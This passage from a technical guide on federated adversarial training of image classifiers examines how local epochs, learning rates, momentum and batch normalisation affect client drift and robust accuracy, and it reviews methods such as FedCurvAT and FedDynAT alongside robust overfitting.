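The number of local epochs, E, determines how much each client trains before the server averages the models. A high E reduces communication. If each client needs 800 epochs in total, training takes 800 rounds with E = 1 but only 40 with E = 20. However, a high E also increases client drift. The longer the clients train separately, the more closely each model fits its own client's data, and the average of very different models can be much worse than a model trained on all the data.

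Drift also occurs in ordinary federated training, but adversarial training appears to increase it. This can lower robust accuracy while clean accuracy still looks normal.

### Counting steps as well as epochs

The amount of training in an epoch depends on how much data a client has. When CIFAR-10 is split equally among five clients, each has 10,000 training images. With batches of 32, an epoch is then 313 steps, including the half-full last batch.

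| Clients | Images per client | Steps per epoch | Steps per round at E = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 782 | 15,640 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 313 | 6,260 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 157 | 3,140 |

Steps matter because each one can move a client's model further from the others. Zhu and colleagues use a result from earlier work on federated averaging that limits this movement for plain SGD:

mean squared distance from the average model ≤ 4 · η² · (S − 1)² · G²

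Here S is the number of local steps per round, η is the learning rate and G limits the typical length of a gradient. With one step per round, the bound on distance is zero because every client computes its only gradient at the shared model. Going from one epoch to twenty, with 313 steps in each, multiplies this bound by about 20. It is only an upper bound, and clients with similar gradients stay much closer together.

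Clients with different amounts of data drift by different amounts. At one epoch per round, a client with 20,000 images takes 625 steps and a client with 1,000 images takes 32. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with five clients, the average distance between the clients' weights and the shared model's after 100 rounds was 23.5 when the clients had equal amounts of data and 28.5 when they didn't. The server could instead set the same number of steps for every client, but 313 steps would take the client with 1,000 images through its data ten times.

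### Why attacks can add to the drift

Because each client attacks its own current model, two clients whose models have diverged turn the same image into different training examples.

Suppose two clients have linear classifiers with weights (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0). Take an image of the positive class with features (0.5, 0.1) and an attack budget of 0.3. The attack again moves each feature against the sign of its weight.

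| Model | Adversarial image | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A, weights (1, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Client B, weights (1, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Average, weights (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The two clients push the second feature in opposite directions, and the averaged model does not use that feature. Both clients therefore train partly against a perturbation that has no effect on the averaged model. Client A's adversarial image is also a weaker attack on client B, reducing B's margin by 0.24 compared with 0.36 for A's own.

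So drift makes the clients' training examples differ, but in this linear case those examples then reduce the drift. For an image of the positive class, a training step changes each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. Client A's second feature is now −0.2, so the step lowers its second weight from 0.2. Client B's is 0.4, so the step raises its second weight from −0.2, which brings the two models closer together.

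Aldahdooh and colleagues suspect a loop in which attacks widen the differences. Such a loop would need a nonlinear network. Zhu and colleagues illustrate one with two clients, synthetic two-dimensional data and a network with one hidden layer. When a client attacked its own model, the model's decision boundary became more biased towards that client's data. They offer this as a potential explanation, but one synthetic example can't establish how often it happens in larger networks.

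The extra drift may also have a simpler cause. In ordinary training, a client with images from only a few classes soon fits them, and its gradients shrink. In adversarial training its loss stays higher, so its gradients probably stay larger, which means a larger G in the formula above, and the model keeps moving. This effect would add drift even if every client attacked the same frozen copy of the shared model, so training clients on such attacks would be one way to separate the two explanations.

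Whatever the cause, measured drift grows with the strength of the attack. When Zhu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget used in training from 1/255 to 4/255 on SVHN, the distance between client models and the shared model increased. CIFAR-10 showed the same trend. They also measured how far robust accuracy fell between the best round and the last.

| Dataset | Training budget | Fall in robust accuracy, in points |
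|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13.1 |
| SVHN | 1/255 | 4.7 |
| SVHN | 2/255 | 5.6 |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 6.4 |

Drift and late losses rise together here, but without centralised runs at the same budgets, some of the loss could be ordinary overfitting.

The distance between clients can grow simply because the weights grow, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that the clients are diverging. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with equal clients, it rose from 11.6 at round 10 to 23.5 at round 100, whereas Aldahdooh and colleagues found that differences between clients had mostly vanished after ten rounds. Zhu and colleagues measured the distance over all the weights of a convolutional network, with ten local epochs per round. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared only the direction of the final layer, in transformers that trained for one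 local epoch per round.

### What happened when clients trained for longer

Shah and colleagues ran the first detailed experiments on local epochs in federated adversarial training. They trained two convolutional networks, Network-in-Network (NIN) and VGG-9, on CIFAR-10, and a smaller network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on a balanced version of EMNIST.

Every training image was adversarial, generated by ten-step PGD at the usual perturbation budgets. The federations had two, five or ten clients with heavily skewed data. With two clients on CIFAR-10, each client held 99% of the images in five classes and 1% in the other five. With ten clients, 82% of each client's images came from a single class. The learning rate stayed constant.

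The run of about 800 rounds mentioned earlier used NIN with five clients and one local epoch per round. With more local epochs, robust accuracy rose much faster and nearly reached the final level of that run, but then fell substantially as training continued. It is unclear which values of E produced these curves, because they are listed as 1, 5 and 20 in the text but as 1, 20 and 50 in the figure caption.

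The final accuracies are easier to determine. The table shows plain averaging with five clients. The total is the number of rounds multiplied by E.

| Network | E | Rounds | Total local epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 1 | 800 | 800 | 67.5% | 36.0% |
| NIN | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 67.1% | 27.8% |
| NIN | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 63.8% | 24.5% |
| VGG-9 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 69.0% | 35.7% |
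| VGG-9 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 67.7% | 31.3% |
| VGG-9 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 64.0% | 30.6% |
| EMNIST network | 1 | 150 | 150 | 83.5% | 58.0% |
| EMNIST network | 5 | 50 | 250 | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| EMNIST network | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 74.1% | 47.0% |

Robust accuracy falls as E rises in all three networks. But the runs also differ in number of rounds and total training, so some of the drop may come from training for too long. In the VGG-9 runs, for example, a client made more than eight times as many passes over its data at E = 50 as at E = 1.

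The fairest comparison is between NIN at E = 1 and E = 20, because the total numbers of epochs are similar (800 and 1,000). Clean accuracy differs by less than half a point, while robust accuracy differs by more than eight points, so twenty local epochs would seem harmless if only clean accuracy were measured.

NIN's robust accuracy fell even more with two clients than with five, from 39.5% at E = 1 to 27.5% after 50 rounds at E = 20. This may be partly because each client took 15,640 steps per round, two and a half times as many as in the five-client setup. The data split also changed with the number of clients, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of steps.

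Shah and colleagues explain the late fall by citing earlier studies of centralised adversarial training, which found that the adversarial examples from the later part of training matter most to the final model. On this account, drift does little harm in the early rounds, whose examples will be superseded, but more harm later, when each client is training against attacks that suit only its own model.

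All of these runs used skewed data. The IID experiments used only one local epoch, so they don't show how many would work when clients have similar data.

### Where in the network the models diverge

Shah and colleagues measured drift directly using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which compares two networks' activations rather than their weights.

1. Pass the same images through both networks and record the output of every neuron in a given layer.
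2. In each network, find the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation across the images.
3. Measure how strongly the combinations in one network correlate with those in the other, and average the correlations into a score between 0 and 1.

A high score means the two layers represent the images similarly, even if one network has its neurons in a different order or on a different scale, so a low score means the representations have drifted apart.

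They compared two of the five NIN clients. The two were much more similar at E = 20 than at E = 50. At E = 50, similarity was generally lower under adversarial training than under ordinary training, most clearly in the layers near the output. The first four convolutional layers drifted little in any run. Aldahdooh and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers, where the clients' first layers came to agree with the shared model's but the ninth layers still differed.

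The comparison at E = 50 is the most direct evidence that attacks add to drift, because the network, data and number of local epochs were the same with and without attacks. However, it uses only one pair of clients and has no repeated runs.

### Penalising drift with FedCurvAT

If long local training is unavoidable, the clients can be held together by changing what they minimise. Shah and colleagues adapted FedCurv, an existing method for ordinary federated learning, and called the adversarial version FedCurvAT. Client k minimises its adversarial loss plus λ times this penalty:

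R_k(θ) = Σ over other clients j of Σ over weights i of I_ji · (θ_i − θ_ji)²

Here θ_ji is the value of weight i that client j returned in the previous round. I_ji is the corresponding entry of the Fisher information, which measures how much client j's predictions would change if that weight changed. The penalty for changing a weight is therefore larger when other clients' predictions depend on it more.

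Suppose two other clients ended the previous round with values of 0.4 and 0.8 for some weight, and their Fisher values for it are 10 and 1. Setting the weight to 0.5 gives a penalty of 10 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.3² = 0.19, while setting it to 0.7 gives 10 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.1² = 0.91. The penalty is lowest at about 0.44, close to the value of the client that relies on the weight more.

The strength λ also needs tuning. Shah and colleagues searched values from 0, which is plain averaging, to 100. With two clients and E = 20, they chose 5 for both CIFAR-10 networks and 0.01 for the EMNIST network. They raised λ when they increased E or the number of clients. A very high value prevents clients from learning anything from their own data.

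With five clients and 50 rounds, the penalty helped NIN most when local training was longest. It raised robust accuracy from 27.8% to 31.0% at E = 20 and from 24.5% to 32.0% at E = 50. VGG-9 gained nothing at E = 20 and 1.4 points at E = 50. On EMNIST the gain was 1.7 points at E = 5 and 3.4 at E = 20. None of these results matched plain averaging at E = 1 with more rounds.

### Reducing the number of epochs with FedDynAT

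If drift does most of its harm late in training, clients can train for many epochs in the early rounds and few in the later ones. FedDynAT, which Shah and colleagues also proposed, combines such a schedule with the FedCurvAT penalty. The number of local epochs in round t is

E_t = E₀ · γ^⌊t / F⌋, rounded to a whole number

E₀ is the starting value, γ is the factor by which it shrinks and F is the number of rounds between reductions. The brackets around t / F mean rounding down, so E stays constant within each block of F rounds. One of their schedules started at 50 and halved every five rounds. Rounding up, so that E never reaches zero, it runs like this:

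| Rounds | Local epochs per round | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50 | 250 |
| 6–10 | 25 | 375 |
| 11–15 | 13 | 440 |
| 16–20 | 7 | 475 |
| 21–25 | 4 | 495 |
| 26–30 | 2 | 505 |
| 31–50 | 1 | 525 |

Almost half of the training happens in the first five rounds. The schedule totals 525 epochs, about half what a fixed E = 20 requires over 50 rounds, so it saves computation as well as communication.

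The next table gives robust accuracy after 50 rounds. For the fixed-E columns, Shah and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 20 epochs and reported the run with the best clean accuracy. Another value of E may therefore have given a more robust model.

| Network and clients | Fixed E, plain averaging | Fixed E, FedCurvAT | Decaying E, plain averaging | FedDynAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN, 2 | 38.5% | 37.8% | 34.3% | 38.0% |
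| NIN, 5 | 27.8% | 31.0% | 34.8% | 35.3% |
| NIN, 10 | 25.4% | 30.7% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| VGG-9, 2 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 35.9% | 39.0% |
| VGG-9, 5 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.6% |
| VGG-9, 10 | 29.0% | 28.3% | 32.2% | 32.7% |
| EMNIST network, 2 | 65.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% |
| EMNIST network, 5 | 54.3% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| EMNIST network, 10 | 47.5% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 54.7% |

FedDynAT beat plain averaging with a fixed E in only one of the three cases with two clients, but it did so in every case with five or ten clients, by 0.6 to 7.5 points. Most of that improvement came from the schedule. For NIN with five clients, the schedule alone added seven points and the penalty another half point. On EMNIST with five or ten clients, the schedule did slightly better without the penalty. Each result is a single figure with no reported spread, so differences of less than a point mean little.

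Compared with one local epoch per round (E = 1), the schedule mainly reduces the number of rounds needed. For NIN with five clients, FedDynAT reached 35.9% robust accuracy in 100 rounds, while plain averaging at E = 1 took 800 rounds to reach 36.0%. VGG-9 needed 50 rounds instead of 300, and the EMNIST network needed 50 instead of 150, again with nearly equal accuracy.

With ten clients, plain averaging at E = 1 was so slow that NIN had not converged after 1,400 rounds, nor had VGG-9 after 900. Under plain averaging, VGG-9 had a clean accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 65.0% with FedDynAT, but its robust accuracy was 33.9%, more than a percentage point higher than with FedDynAT.

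Counting rounds overstates how much communication FedDynAT saves, because its penalty needs extra traffic. Each client uploads its Fisher values along with its weights, which doubles the upload. The server can send the information for the penalty as two model-sized sums over clients, which triples the download. A FedDynAT round then moves five model-sized messages per client, compared with two for plain averaging. In the NIN comparison, FedDynAT uses 500 messages per client and plain averaging uses 1,600, which is still a large saving. On EMNIST, the totals are 250 and 300. Plain averaging with a decaying schedule would use 100 messages on EMNIST, and it was at least as robust.

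The drift measurements match this ranking. SVCCA similarity was lowest for plain averaging at E = 50, higher for FedCurvAT at E = 50 and highest for FedDynAT. But by the later stages FedDynAT's clients trained for far fewer epochs per round, which should reduce drift on its own.

### Whether later experiments agree

Two later groups compared different numbers of local epochs. Zhu and colleagues used five clients with skewed data and tested against twenty-step PGD. Dang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds and tested it against seven-step PGD. Their comparison, from December 2025, seems to be the only recent one.

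| Experiment | E | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.6% | 33.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57.5% | 32.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, SVHN | 1 | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, SVHN | 2 | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Dang and colleagues, 5 clients | 1 | 72.1% | 70% |
| Dang and colleagues, 5 clients | 3 | 81.3% | 65% |
| Dang and colleagues, 10 clients | 1 | 73.6% | 78% |
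| Dang and colleagues, 10 clients | 3 | 78.6% | 68% |

In every pair, the run with one local epoch has the higher robust accuracy, but the size of the gain varies between studies. Zhu and colleagues used the same network, dataset and split as Shah and colleagues, yet their robust accuracy rose by only 0.6 points under PGD, or 1.6 under another strong attack, when they cut local training from ten epochs to one.

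One possible reason is that their standard run of 100 rounds stopped before the benefit appeared. At E = 1 that is 100 local epochs, an eighth of what Shah and colleagues needed for convergence. Robust accuracy also declined late in training at every value of E they tried, and they concluded that changing E could not remove the decline. The 13-point fall between the best and last rounds at a budget of 8/255 is much larger than any difference they found between values of E.

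The figures from Dang and colleagues are hard to trust. With ten clients and one local epoch, accuracy under PGD is higher than clean accuracy, which should not happen if the attack works. Accuracy under PGD is also well above accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Under FGSM, training for three local epochs instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 56.2% to 54.7% with five clients and raised it from 51.4% to 55.5% with ten.

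They added random noise to the test images, which may have disrupted the attacks. They also gave every client 500 shared images per class, so their clients probably drifted less than those in the other experiments. The rise in clean accuracy may simply be due to three times as much training.

Other researchers have chosen a value of E without comparing alternatives. Aldahdooh and colleagues use one local epoch, following advice for highly skewed data, and point out that a decaying schedule cannot reduce it further. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* uses more local epochs for non-IID data than for IID data, although drift would suggest using fewer.

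Theory for ordinary training is more favourable to long local training. In *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the error on new data into how far training still is from fitting the training data and how much the model would change if a single training example were different. More local steps reduce the first part faster but increase the second, whose upper bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. On balance, more local steps lowered the upper bound on the error at the best point in training.

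That is compatible with the adversarial results. Zeng and colleagues assume a local learning rate that shrinks in proportion to the number of local steps, so a client moves about as far in a long round as in a short one. Shah and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so their clients could move much further at high E. The benefit also applies only at the best point in training, after which adversarial training can lose a lot of robustness.

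### Picking a value

For skewed data, one local epoch per round is the safest starting point if the clients can exchange models that often. Hospitals with fast connections usually can, because the attacks make each epoch so slow that exchanging a model after every one adds relatively little to the total time. Clients with very large datasets could average more than once per epoch, as Zizzo and colleagues did in their MNIST experiments.

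When rounds are scarce, a decaying schedule with plain averaging is the obvious thing to try next. It adds no traffic, needs no λ, and accounted for most of FedDynAT's gains with five clients. With two clients, however, adding FedDynAT's penalty improved results in all three networks. The exact schedule matters less than ending at or near one epoch, and a fixed E of 20 is hard to justify on these results.

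If robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy holds steady, the cause may be drift or overfitting. The server can resume training with E = 1 from a model saved before the fall. If robust accuracy then holds or rises over a similar number of local steps, long local training probably caused the fall. If it falls again, a lower E is unlikely to help and the federation should stop training earlier.

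## Choosing learning rates, batch size and the stopping point

Shah and colleagues kept the client learning rate the same when they raised the number of local epochs. The distance a client can move in a round depends on both settings, so a lower rate might have prevented some of the loss in robust accuracy, and the two have to be chosen together.

### How far a client moves in a round

If no gradient is longer than G, a client that takes S steps of plain SGD at a client learning rate of η ends the round at most η × S × G from the shared model. If the gradients barely change during the round and the server learning rate is η_s, the round amounts to one gradient step with learning rate η_s × η × S.

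The two learning rates are not interchangeable, as an example with a single weight w shows. Client A's loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. Client B's loss is 2(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1 and rises more steeply. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 0.8, so centralised training would settle there. The next table shows where federated averaging settles.

| Client rate, η | Local steps, S | η × S | Final value of w |
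|---|---|---|---|
| Any small value | 1 | η | 0.800 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.778 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.608 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.604 |

The final value depends almost entirely on the product η × S. When this product is large, each client gets close to its own optimum before the server averages, and the result moves towards the midpoint of 0.5.

Changing the server rate would not correct this error. Training settles where the clients' average change is zero, whatever server rate multiplies that change. The server rate therefore affects whether and how quickly training settles, but not where. A server rate below 1 can still be useful when few clients take part in each round. At 0.5, the new model is halfway between the old one and the clients' average, so an unusual group of clients has less influence. The FE-MNIST experiment, with three users per round, would be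 well suited to testing this.

Lowering the client learning rate over time corrects the error because η × S shrinks towards zero. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, cite an earlier proof that federated averaging needs a decaying rate to converge. They multiply the client rate by 0.999 after every round, which leaves 37% of its initial value after 1,000 rounds.

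FedDynAT's schedule of local epochs has a similar effect. Reducing E from 50 to 1 at a constant learning rate makes η × S fifty times smaller. A decaying learning rate might therefore produce some of the same gain in robustness, but it would not save computation. Shah and colleagues did not compare the two.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Li, Song and Yang (2022), in *Federated Adversarial Learning*, gave what they believe to be the first convergence proof for adversarial training under federated averaging. Li and colleagues presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. The proof relies on these assumptions:

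- The network has one hidden layer of h units and a single numerical output. Training changes only the weights into the hidden layer, and the output weights keep their random starting values.
- The loss is convex in the network's output, and it changes by no more than the output does.
- All clients have the same number of examples and take part in every round. Each local step uses all of a client's data, so S local steps are S passes.
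- Every input has length 1, and any two training inputs are at least a distance δ apart. The attacker can move an input by a distance of at most ρ, measured as ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) rather than per pixel.
- The data are separable by some γ > 0 with γ ≤ δ(δ − 2ρ). This requires δ to be greater than 2ρ, so that no two inputs can be changed into the same one.

The data do not have to be IID. Let n be the total number of training examples, d the number of input features and τ a target loss between 0 and 1. The theorem states that there is a quantity Q, polynomial in (n/τ)^(1/γ), for which the following settings are sufficient:

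- client learning rate η = 1/S
- server learning rate η_s = 1/poly(n, Q, 1/τ)
- number of rounds T ≥ poly(Q/τ)
- network width h ≥ poly(d, (n/τ)^(1/γ))

Here "poly" stands for some polynomial that the theorem does not specify. With these settings, the adversarial training loss falls to τ or lower in at least one round with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(h^(1/3))) over the random starting weights. This bound approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

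The condition η = 1/S comes from the need to keep the weights near their starting values, where the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. Li and colleagues show that after t rounds no hidden unit's weights have moved further than

η_s · η · t · S / h^(1/3)

Setting η = 1/S cancels the effect of the number of local steps. By the same logic as in the example with one weight, a client that goes from one pass per round to twenty must then divide its learning rate by twenty. Twenty steps at a twentieth of the rate move the model about as far as one full-sized step, so the extra local work no longer saves many rounds.

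The other conditions are far from practice. The theorem requires δ < ½, so γ is below ¼ and 1/γ is above 4. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a target loss of 0.01, (n/τ)^(1/γ) is more than 6 × 10²⁶, even with the most favourable data. The detailed proof also assumes a width of at least order τ⁻¹², which is 10²⁴ hidden units at the same target. Li and colleagues, who used 128 hidden units in their own experiment, call this requirement impractical and expect that the exponent could be reduced to about 3.

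The proof's server learning rate is just as unrealistic. With five clients and 10²⁴ hidden units, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which must then be divided by another polynomial. The published experiments use a rate of 1.

The theorem also covers only the loss on training data, so a model could satisfy it and still fail on new images. Li and colleagues define this loss using adversarial examples that the clients generated against their own local models, then evaluate the shared model on them. An attack on the shared model itself could do more damage. Aldahdooh and colleagues add that the result covers only uniform averaging, not rules that weight clients by how similar their models are.

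For ordinary training, the theory covers more realistic networks. *FedAvg Converges to Zero Training Loss Linearly for Overparameterized Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for networks with several layers, again without assumptions about how the clients' data differ. Nobody seems to have extended that proof to adversarial examples. Someone setting up a federation can use the theory only for the direction of the adjustment, which is to lower the client learning rate when S is larger.

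### The learning rates in published experiments

Most experiments on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks use SGD at 0.01 with momentum 0.9. Other experiments use very different rates.

| Study | Data | Client learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | CIFAR-10, with transformers | 0.1 |
| Ding and colleagues | SVHN | 0.01 |
| Zizzo and colleagues | FE-MNIST | 0.004 with SGD |
| Shah and colleagues | EMNIST | 0.0001 with Adam |
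| Li and colleagues | Synthetic, two features | 0.00001 or 0.000005 with SGD |

The highest rate is 20,000 times the lowest, but the networks, data and optimisers differ too much for the rates to be comparable.

At least some of these values came from earlier work. Zizzo and colleagues took their FE-MNIST set-up from LEAF, a general benchmark for federated learning, including the batch size of 10. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they adapted a set-up from earlier work on malicious clients, using Adam and changing the batch size from 83 to the more common 64. Aldahdooh and colleagues used a higher learning rate for adversarial training than for ordinary training, which suggests that they adjusted it to some extent. The learning rate of 0.01 that recurs on CIFAR-10 looks more like a convention than the result of a search.

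Nobody seems to have published a sweep of the client learning rate for adversarial training under federated averaging on a standard image dataset. The closest is a small experiment by Li and colleagues with four clients, 800 training points in two classes and 5% of the labels flipped. They scaled the data to make three versions, with classes that were easier or harder to separate. A rate of 0.00001 worked for the two easier versions, but training on the hardest diverged until they halved the rate. Without attacks, training converged on all three versions after about 40 rounds.

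Li and colleagues interpret this as support for their theorem that harder data require a smaller server rate. The evidence is weak. They compared only two rates, and scaling the inputs also changes the size of the gradients. Before scaling, each cluster of points had a standard deviation of 1, so the attack's budget of 0.0314 was tiny by comparison. The experiment shows that a rate can be stable in one case and not in another, but it doesn't provide a usable range of rates for images.

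### Batch size, momentum and Adam

On FE-MNIST, Zizzo and colleagues found that training converged more slowly with batches of more than ten images, though they gave no figures for the larger batches. The simplest explanation is that larger batches mean fewer steps. A user with 200 images takes 20 steps per epoch with batches of ten but only 4 with batches of fifty. At the same learning rate, η × S is then one fifth as large, so each round makes less progress.

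An operator who wants larger batches, perhaps because the clients' hardware runs them more efficiently, could raise the learning rate in proportion. Multiplying both by five leaves the product of the learning rate and the number of steps per epoch unchanged. However, larger steps can make training unstable, which limits this adjustment, and Zizzo and colleagues did not report trying it.

Momentum also changes how far a client moves. With momentum μ, each update adds the new gradient to μ times the previous update. With a constant gradient, the steps would grow to about 1/(1 − μ) times their length without momentum, or ten times at μ = 0.9. In federated averaging the server usually averages only the weights, so each client may restart its momentum from zero every round. In this example, the client would then move about 4 times as far as without momentum in a round of 10 steps, but almost 10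 times as far in a round of 313. Momentum therefore adds to the effect of more local steps, and a learning rate chosen for short rounds may be too high for long ones.

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Clients with different data build up different estimates, so the same gradient produces different steps at different clients. *Faster Adaptive Federated Learning* (2022) shows by counterexample that simply combining such a method with periodic averaging can diverge, and recommends that clients share their estimates. Zizzo and colleagues got good results with Adam on MNIST, but their clients averaged after every batch and had little time to drift apart. SGD is less risky than Adam when rounds are long and client data is skewed.

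Clients should all use the same hyperparameters, whatever values are chosen. Lachnit and Karame let each client draw its learning rate, momentum, weight decay, batch size and number of local epochs at random. In four of six runs, clean accuracy stayed below 25%. These runs used ordinary training and included malicious clients, so the random settings may not be the only cause of the low accuracy.

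### Averaging batch normalisation

Federated averaging also averages the running means and variances that batch normalisation computes on each client's data. The result is not in general the mean and variance of the pooled data, and no choice of learning rate can correct this.

Suppose the values at some point in the network have mean 0 and variance 1 at one client, and mean 4 and variance 1 at another client of equal size. Averaging the two means gives the correct pooled mean of 2. Averaging the two variances gives 1, but the pooled variance is 5 because the clients' means are far apart. The shared model then divides by 1 instead of √5, which makes its values more than twice as large as they should be.

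The server can correct the variance from the numbers it already receives. It adds each client's squared mean to its variance, averages the results and subtracts the square of the pooled mean:

((1 + 0²) + (1 + 4²)) / 2 − 2² = 9 − 4 = 5

Even the corrected figure is approximate, because the clients collected their statistics with local models that had already diverged, whereas the shared model uses the averaged weights. Clients can get more accurate statistics by running some batches through the shared model after averaging and recomputing them.

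Adversarial training makes batch-normalisation statistics harder to estimate accurately. Unless clients keep separate statistics for clean and adversarial images, as in FedRBN, the running averages depend on the proportion of adversarial images and shift when the server changes that proportion during training. The averages are also noisy with batches of ten.

Another solution is to use a layer that stores no such statistics. Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute the mean and variance within each image, so the server has no statistics to average and the batch size does not affect the normalisation. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation. For a new convolutional model with very different clients, group normalisation is the simpler choice, although it may need its own learning rate.

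### Effects on other kinds of attack

The learning rate can also affect robustness without adversarial training, and in opposite directions for different attacks. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and attacked them at a budget of 8/255, without access to the models' weights. In the transfer attack, the attacker uses ten other models to create adversarial images that may also fool the target. In the query attack, the attacker can send the target up to 500 inputs per image and use the scores it returns.

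For the distributed versions, Zimmer and Karame divided the training data among several models and averaged the models' outputs. The next table shows what happened when they reduced the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001.

| Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, all the data | 95% → 89% | 0% → 31% | 26% → 20% |
| Three, IID data | 92% → 83% | 7% → 66% | 48% → 32% |
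| Three, non-IID data | 90% → 81% | 21% → 63% | 42% → 31% |
| Seven, IID data | 86% → 74% | 63% → 67% | 41% → 29% |

They attribute the opposite trends to the smoothness of the trained model, meaning how gradually its loss changes with the input. A higher learning rate tends to produce a smoother model. An attacker who can query a smoother model has to change an image more to fool it, but images made to fool other models are more likely to fool it too.

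With three models, reducing the learning rate raised accuracy under the transfer attack by 59 points. With seven models, the gain was only four points, because they already resisted the attack at the higher rate. The loss in clean accuracy was larger, at twelve points.

These results are little help in setting η in federated adversarial training, because the models were not adversarially trained and averaging the outputs of separate models is very different from averaging their weights. A low learning rate is also a poor substitute for adversarial training. Compared with the best settings that Zimmer and Karame found for a single model, an adversarially trained model was 18 points more accurate under the transfer attack and 38 points more accurate under the query attack. The results do show that comparing learning rates under only one kind of attack can favour the wrong rate.

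Honest clients' settings also affect how well backdoor attacks succeed. In these attacks, malicious clients train the shared model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern. Lachnit and Karame simulated this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious. When they raised the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the attackers' highest achievable success rate fell by 4 to 52 percentage points, depending on which of four attacks was used.

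Lachnit and Karame found that raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.2 weakened backdoors considerably and kept clean accuracy about the same. They argue that a higher rate makes honest updates larger relative to malicious ones and makes the model less likely to memorise unusual patterns. The first reason holds only if the attackers do not raise their own rate to match. These results come from ordinary training. In federated adversarial training, a higher rate also increases drift, so a federation that wants protection against both backdoors and adversarial examples would have to test robust accuracy before adopting a higher rate.

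### Weight decay and robust overfitting

Some of the sensitivity in federated adversarial training comes from adversarial training itself. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained a centralised model on CIFAR-10 and tracked its accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD at 8/255. This accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after they first lowered the learning rate. It had fallen to 48.6% by the end of training, although the model kept improving on the training images, an effect known as robust overfitting. None of the other remedies they tried, including stronger regularisation and data augmentation, improved much on stopping early.

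Results are also sensitive to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that a slightly different value could reduce robust accuracy by more than seven points, as much as many of the improvements that papers attribute to new methods. Two federated experiments with different weight decay can therefore differ substantially for reasons unrelated to federation. A federation should copy this value from a well-tested recipe for centralised adversarial training rather than from one for ordinary federated training.

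Robust overfitting could account for part of the 13-point drop that Zhu and colleagues saw late in training, since a centralised model can lose eight points to it. The difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of federation, because the networks and schedules differ.

Federated averaging needs a decaying client learning rate to converge to the right solution, but in the centralised experiment overfitting began soon after the rate dropped. Shah and colleagues' run with one local epoch and a constant rate was still improving after hundreds of rounds, which is consistent with the drop triggering the overfitting. Their networks were small, though, which may have protected them from overfitting. A reasonable compromise is to keep the rate constant for most of training, lower it once robust accuracy levels off, and then watch closely for that accuracy to fall.

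### When to stop

Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees a low loss in at least one round, but not necessarily in the last. The experiments also support saving models during training, and the server can store a copy every few rounds with almost no overhead. Choosing among the copies requires measuring robust accuracy on held-out images, because neither clean accuracy nor the loss on adversarial training images reliably indicates robust overfitting.

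The held-out set has to be large enough to keep sampling error small. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy of 35%, the standard error is about 1.5 points. If the server picks the best of twenty equally good models and their errors are independent, the chosen model's measured accuracy will be almost three points too high on average. The bias is smaller when all the models are tested on the same images, but it doesn't disappear. The final accuracy should therefore be measured on images that weren't used to choose the model.

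In most of their experiments with malicious clients, Zizzo and colleagues reported each model at the round with the highest robust accuracy. One of their MNIST runs used Trimmed Mean, a rule that discards extreme values before averaging, against clients trying to stop training from converging. Its robust accuracy peaked at 46.2% and then dropped quickly, so a federation that kept only the final model would have had less protection.

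## Tuning these settings without seeing client data

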